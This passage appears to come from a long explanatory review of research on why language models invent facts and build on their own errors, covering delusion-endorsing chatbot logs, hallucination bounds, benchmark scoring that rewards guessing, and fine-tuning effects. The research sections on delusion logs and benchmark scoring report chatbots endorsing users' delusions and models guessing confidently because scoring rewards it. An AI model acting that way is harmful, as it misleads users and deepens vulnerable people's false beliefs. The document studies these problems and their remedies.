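Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of a wrong solution raised accuracy, but to no more than about half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

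The user's question was in the context throughout these tests, so missing information cannot explain why the model ignored it. Imitation of the preceding text explains this better than a false belief about the world does.

### Where models learn to recover

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined these mistakes in 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read 15,282 solutions and marked failures such as invalid inferences and factual errors. The table shows how often a text-only model still reached the right answer when its solution contained at least one failure.

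| Test | Reasoning models | Models that answer more directly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2, logic | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The percentages include some right answers that didn't involve any correction, because the list of failures includes shortcuts and lucky guesses, and lucky guesses are right by definition. On LogiQA2, the more direct models took shortcuts in 34% of their solutions, compared with 20% for the reasoning models, and these shortcuts often led to the right answer. The more direct models' higher rate on that test is therefore weak evidence that they are better at correcting mistakes.

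Among solutions with a failure, those in which the model explicitly revised an earlier step reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. This correlation doesn't show that self-correction caused the recovery, since a model may be more likely to correct itself on problems it can solve.

Nyandwi and colleagues also compared two Olmo 3 7B checkpoints taken after SFT and before any DPO or reinforcement learning. The Think model corrected itself in 34.5% of its solutions and the Instruct model in 1.0%. A model can therefore correct itself often without having had reinforcement learning, although it may have learned to do so from replies written by models that had.

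Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT model, so this second round of fine-tuning, which used direct answers as examples, seems to have removed nearly all visible self-correction. The model might still be able to correct itself, since the training may also have made its answers too short to contain many corrections.

Models may begin to correct themselves even earlier, in pretraining. Silver and colleagues point to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero came to check its own work. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model already produces, so the base model must have written at least a few useful corrections. Silver and colleagues also found ordinary chat models interrupting themselves with phrases such as "Hold on". They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

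The worked-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data could be one source of this ability. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen it, but neither the Olmo comparison nor the Qwen3 result measures by how much. The Olmo comparison ends before reinforcement learning, and the Qwen3 result combines the effect of training with that of removing old reasoning from the history.

### Agents and long conversations

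Self-conditioning could be particularly harmful for agents, because they act over many turns and keep a record of their actions. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent tests and judged that something similar to self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

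These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement. An agent may also repeat an action because it fails to generate a better one, regardless of what is in its history.

The largest study of real conversations, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the 19 people came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Many had developed grand pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot or believed that it was conscious.

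An automatic classifier marked each message that endorsed a delusion, which included 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each such message makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades over time. For a chatbot's next message, the model has the form

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's own. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each influence, and α is the baseline. A similar equation describes the user's messages. The half-lives in the table are measured in turns taken by the speaker being influenced.

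| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but that influence faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself was weaker but lasted several turns. Averaged over all the chatbots' messages, the accumulated influence of their own earlier messages was the largest of the four influences, at 1.09 on the log-odds scale. That roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion, which would raise the probability from a typical baseline of about 7% to about 19%.

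The analysis shows that one message helps predict another, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. If a conversation stays on a delusional topic for ten turns, consecutive messages will resemble each other even if neither speaker is influenced by their own words. Users' influence on themselves had nearly the same strength and half-life as chatbots' influence on themselves, as one would expect if much of both came from the topic.

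Even if the influence is causal, the logs don't show how it works. A chatbot might treat its earlier claims as evidence, imitate the tone of the conversation, or keep agreeing with a user who wants agreement. At least ten of the 19 people mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers could not identify the model for another eight. A chatbot that reasons before each reply might behave differently, but the running-total experiment tested that only on arithmetic, where the right answer was always available in the prompt.

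## Why do base models invent facts, and why does this outlast fine-tuning?

A base model invents facts because it has to assign probabilities to answers it had no way of learning, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities. Fine-tuning reduces the problem but doesn't end it, perhaps partly because most tests score a wrong guess no lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make both arguments in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

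The argument explains the first invented fact but not the errors a model builds on it. In the earlier example with four possible authors, it accounts for the 75% chance that the first name is wrong, but not for the unjustified confidence that follows, which is the auto-suggestive error. The argument would apply equally to a program that produced a whole document in one step, without using its own earlier output.

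### Writing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a well-fitted base model that rarely wrote falsehoods could also be used to judge validity accurately. So if the training data isn't enough to judge whether certain statements are valid, a well-fitted base model must write some false ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. In the judging task, half of the test statements come from real text and half are random picks from E. To use the base model as a judge, one looks up the probability it gives to a statement and accepts the statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The bound is

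err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- err_judge is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it would accept with the share of real text that those statements make up.

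The judge can make a mistake by accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one. If it accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice what the statement adds to the judge's error rate. The true statements it rejects make up some share of real text. When δ is small, the model gives all rejected statements, true and false, a total probability about equal to that share. The true ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

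Suppose there are 1,000 people whose birthdays appear equally often in real text, and the training text includes 800 of those birthdays. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A well-fitted model has memorised the 800 birthdays. For each of the other 200 people it has only the name, so it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates.

Each statement about those 200 people gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the judge rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the real text, which is 10% of the whole test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.1 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false birthdays is 19.9%.

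All the training text in this example was true. The model errs because predicting new text requires it to give some probability to statements that weren't in its training text. It could avoid errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it has learned, but it would then give a total probability of 1 to statements that make up 80% of real text. δ would be 0.2, the bound would drop below zero, and the loss would be infinite on any new text about the other 200 people.

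### Birthdays that occur once

A developer can't directly count the facts missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimated their share from the facts that occur exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we removed one mention at random from the training text, and it was the only mention of its fact, that fact would be new to a model trained on the rest. The share of mentions whose fact appears only once is thus a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will contain a new fact.

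The 2023 bound covered neither questions nor replies such as "I don't know", and the 2025 paper added both. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E_q| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, and |E_q| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If a fifth of birthday mentions occur once, s is 0.2, and |E_q| is 364. The paper concludes that a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. With δ at zero, the full formula comes close to that figure only for large datasets:

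| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s, so a calibrated model's error rate doesn't have to be much higher than 20%.

The result assumes that no pattern connects the answers. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule. The result also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

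The one-fifth figure is a share of mentions, not of people. If the text mentions 200 people once each and 800 people ten times each, a fifth of the people appear only once, but they account for only 2.4% of the mentions. The theorem also assumes that each fact has a single wording and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when trained on real text, which meets neither condition.

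Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. If 30% of the replies to a question are "I don't know", the calibrated algorithm outputs "I don't know" 30% of the time, whether or not it has seen the answer. The replies depend on what their authors knew, and that knowledge is the same latent confounder that causes the auto-suggestive error.

More training text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

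### Calibration

The bound matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement the judge accepts by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. For a factor close to 1, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make it hasn't finished training.

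This is a weak form of calibration because it compares totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would satisfy it.

Fine-tuning allows a model to give up calibration and so escape the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a fact, but it would predict text very poorly. They conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for base models.

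### Models too weak for the task

A base model can also get things wrong when the data does contain a pattern, because the network can't represent the pattern or hasn't learned it. In that case, the bound uses the lowest err_judge that any model of the same type could achieve instead of err_judge.

The paper's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

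DeepSeek-V3 had a similar problem when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one D. Training a model to reason can fix some errors of this kind, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was not in the model's training data.

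The share of facts seen only once in training probably can't predict invented references, one of the best-known kinds of invented fact. Authors, publishers and indexes all repeat the titles of articles and books, so few titles should occur only once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest, plausibly, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

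### Does the bound describe real models?

In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on it. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

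The rise supports the theory, although the slope is only about half of what the share of facts seen once would give alone. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with that share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied between kinds of model and data, so they treat the bound as a guide rather than a formula for predicting error rates. They also found the positive relationship in larger models fine-tuned on biographies. Neither experiment involved pretraining a large model on web text. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal.

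Miao and Kearns then deliberately made their models miscalibrated by repeating a small share of the training examples, as little as 5%. This reduced false statements by up to 40% while accuracy stayed about the same, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This result fits the theory's prediction that a model can invent fewer facts if it is less well calibrated.

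The 2023 proof also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a looser assumption, in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. It also separates the claim that a calibrated model must invent some facts from the stronger claim that it invents them at roughly the rate at which new facts appear.

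Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under this assumption, a model could discover almost nothing. In science, some untested ideas are far more plausible than others. If a tenth of the plausible ideas are true, a model that proposes them should produce about one discovery for every nine falsehoods. If half are true, it should produce about one for every falsehood.

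Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When that share was higher, the models made more correct proposals that they could not have seen in training. A developer who repeats data to prevent invented facts might therefore also lose some useful guesses.

### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning no longer requires a model to predict text, so it could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. This happens less than it could because of how tests are scored. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better policy however unsure the model is.

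Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions call for a 5 or 6 if a reply is fair but may contain invented facts, and a 3 or 4 if it doesn't meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower range.

The effect on rankings can be large. The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

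| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. Fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were correct, so most of its earlier refusals to answer were justified.

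Benchmarks influence training mainly through developers, who choose data, methods and checkpoints that score well. Reinforcement learning with checked answers can also reward guessing directly. Suppose a model replies eight times to a question it can't answer, saying "I don't know" seven times and making one lucky guess. Under the scoring used for Olmo 3, the guess would get +0.875 and each "I don't know" would get −0.125. If all eight replies were wrong guesses, the model would learn nothing from them.

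Some evidence suggests that this kind of training does harm. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. That figure comes from only two pairs of models. The survey of benchmarks shows that scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing this causes. To test that directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model and change only the scoring.

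### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

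| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 version does.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in both exams and machine learning. Under the proposal, developers would also state the penalty in the question and build it into the main benchmarks, instead of writing more tests for invented facts, since those tests rarely reach the leaderboards. When the penalty is in the question, the same model can do well at every threshold because it doesn't have to guess how cautious to be.

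The 2026 paper tests this on four models that were at or near the frontier when the experiment ran. It uses a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell shows the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
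| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduces accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, however, it helps every model. When the question stated that there was no penalty, the safeguard raised accuracy by one or two points, but in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. That gain is therefore weak evidence of the value of stating the rule.

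### What abstaining costs

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that models need not invent facts, because they can abstain. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) agrees, but shows that for some hard classes of questions, a system that is never wrong may have to leave a great many unanswered.

A model may have to discard many right answers to avoid errors on ordinary questions too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers.

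A model can be calibrated and still be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but setting a minimum confidence for answering would make it answer either every question or none. To abstain usefully, a model also needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Would new scoring be enough?

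Stating the penalty in the question did not make the four models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so never answering would have scored higher. They abstained more as the penalty rose but remained overconfident. Changing the benchmarks might lead developers to train this overconfidence away, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A chat model has to infer from the conversation whether a mistake would be harmless, such as a wrong meaning for an acronym, or dangerous, such as a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model that has learned to follow a stated confidence threshold could still apply the wrong one when the user doesn't give one.

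Developers can reward abstention before benchmarks change. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing, while *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention without retraining the model. *Abstain-R1* also cites Guo and Li, who attribute overconfident errors to "space-optimal" pressures rather than to rewards for guessing. If such pressures cause much of the problem, better scoring would remove only part of it.

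## When does fine-tuning itself teach a model to invent facts?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to invent facts when it trains the model to state things it has no way of knowing. In SFT, this happens when the example replies contain facts the base model never learned. In reinforcement learning, it can happen when the reward depends only on the final answer, because training then also reinforces any false statements made on the way to a rewarded answer.

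### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described how SFT can teach a model to invent facts. As The Decoder reported, he pictured the base model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. Suppose an SFT example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example teaches it to say what it knows. Another example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the base model never learned that the answer is *Solo*, the example teaches it to give an answer it doesn't know.

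In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated the argument and applied it to models that imitate ChatGPT's replies. Such a model learned different facts in pretraining than ChatGPT did, so imitation trains it to assert some things it never learned and to decline some questions it could have answered. People who write example replies can't easily avoid either problem, because they don't know which facts the base model learned.

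Goldberg distinguished two ways a model could fit an answer it doesn't know. It might memorise that one answer, which he considered harmless, or it might learn to make up plausible answers in general.

A reader of his post objected that SFT had greatly reduced made-up content in InstructGPT. But that result came from tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, and Schulman's argument is about questions a model has to answer from memory.

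### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out what the model already knew, they first put each factual question to it in ten prompts with different example questions, collecting its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but the right answer was Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

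The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model had learned most of the known answers in its training set but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts would have made almost no difference. With further training it memorised the unknown answers too, and test accuracy fell. A simple formula describes the relationship:

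accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, memorising all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage is easiest to see when the training set contains only one kind of fact. Each cell shows accuracy at the best checkpoint, followed by accuracy after 50 passes over the training set.

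| Facts in the training set | All test questions | Questions the base model always got right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before fine-tuning | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model began to get known facts wrong when it memorised unknown ones, so memorisation was not harmless, contrary to what Goldberg had assumed. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were missing from the training set, although the effect there was less than half as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at identifying a company's founder.

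The best training set consisted of facts the model only sometimes got right. Training on the facts it knew best did less to help it use the facts it knew less reliably.

### Forgetting and guessing

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread to other questions as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds, as Schulman predicted. They studied only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and reached a different explanation.

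One study fine-tuned a model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed level.

To find the cause, they taught the models invented facts about invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning facts about the places with city-like names damaged the models' memory of real places, and the damage grew with the number of new facts. Even a million facts about the places with codes did almost no damage. If the training had simply taught a habit of answering without knowledge, the two kinds of name should have done similar harm.

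Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may make mistakes about Milan. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

The result is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. It doesn't fully rule out a learned habit, because a model might treat questions about codes as a separate kind and confine the habit to them. The study also can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to guess about things it never knew, since it counts an error only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

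Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model that can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. It would then give that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, after relabelling the ones unfamiliar to the model, half as B and half as C. The less familiar a test question was, the more the model's choices moved towards B and C. On familiar questions, it still favoured the correct answer.

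They also fine-tuned the model on three versions of a set of trivia questions:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, how often it declined no longer depended on what it knew.

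The third version supports the other half of Schulman's argument, because the model learned to withhold answers it could have given. *PRISM* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can also leave knowledge unused by suppressing the cues that link a question to its subject. The model then gives a generic but plausible answer even when it has stored the right one.

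Stopping fine-tuning early or leaving out unknown facts prevents most of the forgetting, but neither teaches a model to decline instead of guessing. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S only on facts it already answered most reliably, it got 0.6% of the unknown test questions right, and it had not been trained to say "I don't know".

### False statements that lead to a right answer

Reinforcement learning should discourage guessing, because the model writes its own answers and loses reward for the wrong ones. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that it can also reinforce false claims the model makes while reasoning. In their illustration, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, retracts both claims, and correctly gives "Mount Everest" as its final answer. The reward depends only on that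 answer, so training makes the whole text more likely, including the false claims.

Six open models were trained with reinforcement learning: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, Olmo 3 7B Think, and OLMoE, an older model from the same institute as Olmo 3. Each model practised on 3,609 questions about stories and, in a separate run, on 3,609 trivia questions, making eight attempts at each question. When some attempts were right and others wrong, GPT-4.1-mini picked a false statement from one of the right attempts and turned it into a multiple-choice question.

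The researchers tested checkpoints from before and after the training step that rewarded the statement. For a false statement h, the memorisation score is

m(h) = average recall of h after that step − recall of h just before it

Recall is 1 if the checkpoint picks h from the list of options and 0 otherwise. If a model doesn't pick "Arizona" before the step but picks it at four of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.8.

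Recall could also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the answers it already favours. As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from the models' replies to 1,000 questions not used in training. The table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points.

| Questions | Rewarded false statements | Held-out false statements |
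|---|---|---|
| Stories | +5.66 | +0.47 |
| Trivia | +4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | +4.83 | +0.17 |

All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions. On the trivia questions, where the models often backtracked, retracting a statement made almost no difference, with an average gap of about 0.1 points between retracted and unretracted statements. A retraction protects the answer, but the training step still reinforces the text before the retraction.

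Training on the questions a second time didn't reverse the effect. A KL penalty with a small weight (0.001) reduced the score by only 0.52 points, but a stronger penalty might reduce it more.

The effect was generally strongest for the hardest questions. This may be because the scoring rule compares each attempt with the average of its group. When only one attempt in eight is right, it gets seven times as much credit as each right attempt in a group where seven are right. Any false statements in that attempt get the extra credit too.

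In another test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. On average, the models chose it about 30% of the time before the rewarded step and about 22% after, a drop of 7.23 percentage points. There was no consistent decline on the held-out statements.

Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the scores don't measure how often the models would repeat these statements to a user. Because "None of the above" was correct, all the other options were false, so the test shows which falsehood a model prefers, not whether it would choose that falsehood over the truth. Atmakuru and Goyal also measured how probable each false statement was as a continuation of its original question. The probability rose sharply after the rewarded step and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the held-out statements.

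The control is also weak because it comes from different questions, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding a statement from the effect of training on its subject. And the models were improving overall. Over two passes, their accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 8.9 points for stories and 3.2 points for trivia.

### Do reasoning models invent more?

Whether fine-tuning teaches a model to invent facts depends partly on whether false statements in its reasoning count. In a sample of replies with correct final answers from the same experiment, GPT-4.1-mini classified 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a false statement.

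SFT may have contributed to the highest rates. For the story questions, the researchers gave the models more pretraining on the stories, then fine-tuned them on reasoning that GPT-4.1-mini had written with access to the full story. The models had to produce similar reasoning from memory, which is close to the situation Schulman warned about. The false share was 44% to 55% on these questions, compared with 27% to 46% on the trivia questions, where the experiment started from the developers' own fine-tuned models.

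It is less clear whether reasoning training makes the final answers worse. Atmakuru and Goyal cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues, among others, as evidence that reasoning models invent more facts than comparable models without reasoning. But reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. OpenAI's o4-mini gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, mainly because o4-mini rarely declined to answer.

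A test that forces an answer mostly measures knowledge, while one that allows "I don't know" also measures caution, so their error rates aren't comparable. Comparisons between commercial models also mix the effects of reasoning training with those of model size, pretraining data and access to web search. The Olmo 3 checkpoints avoid most of these problems, and their PopQA scores fell with reinforcement learning. But those scores don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, so a more cautious model would also score lower.

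### Demonstrations that match what the model knows

The simplest remedy during SFT is to stop training before the model memorises the unknown facts. This works less well when the training set mixes many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ between tasks. Developers can also remove the unknown facts from the training set, and Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta did something similar when it fine-tuned Llama 3.

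Replacing the training answers that the model didn't already know with "I don't know" changes its behaviour more. The table covers training data in which half of the facts were unknown to the model, and its shares are calculated from the accuracy and response rates that Gekhman and colleagues report.

| Answers to unknown questions in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best checkpoint | 43% | 57% | 0% |
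| True answers, 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best checkpoint | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At the best checkpoint, the new labels cost about 7 points of right answers and removed about 35 points of wrong ones.

Longer replies are harder to correct because they mix known and unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed a method for this called Recall Rewrite:

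1. A helper model splits each example reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. If answers to at least two of the questions support the claim, and answers to no more than two contradict it, the method counts the claim as known.
4. The helper rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

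The researchers applied the method to 3,468 example replies written by volunteers, with Qwen3 4B as the base model, and it kept 79% of the factual claims. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate and were calculated from the other figures they report.

| Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
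|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. An older method, filtering by the model's own probabilities, removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

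The usual summary score for this test rose from 34.1 to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite, but it counts a refusal as a fully supported reply, so it doesn't penalize the model for declining to answer. Becker and colleagues found that the refusals were mostly about people for whom ordinary SFT had produced false claims. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

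Simply replacing the volunteers' replies with the base model's own didn't help. After SFT on the base model's replies, 34% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 36% after SFT on the volunteers' replies. The base model's replies also contain invented facts, which SFT trains the model to repeat.

Kaplan and colleagues limited how far training could change the model, rather than changing the data. In their self-distillation method, they fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy, then penalized further training for moving the model's predictions away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, also preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new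 ones.

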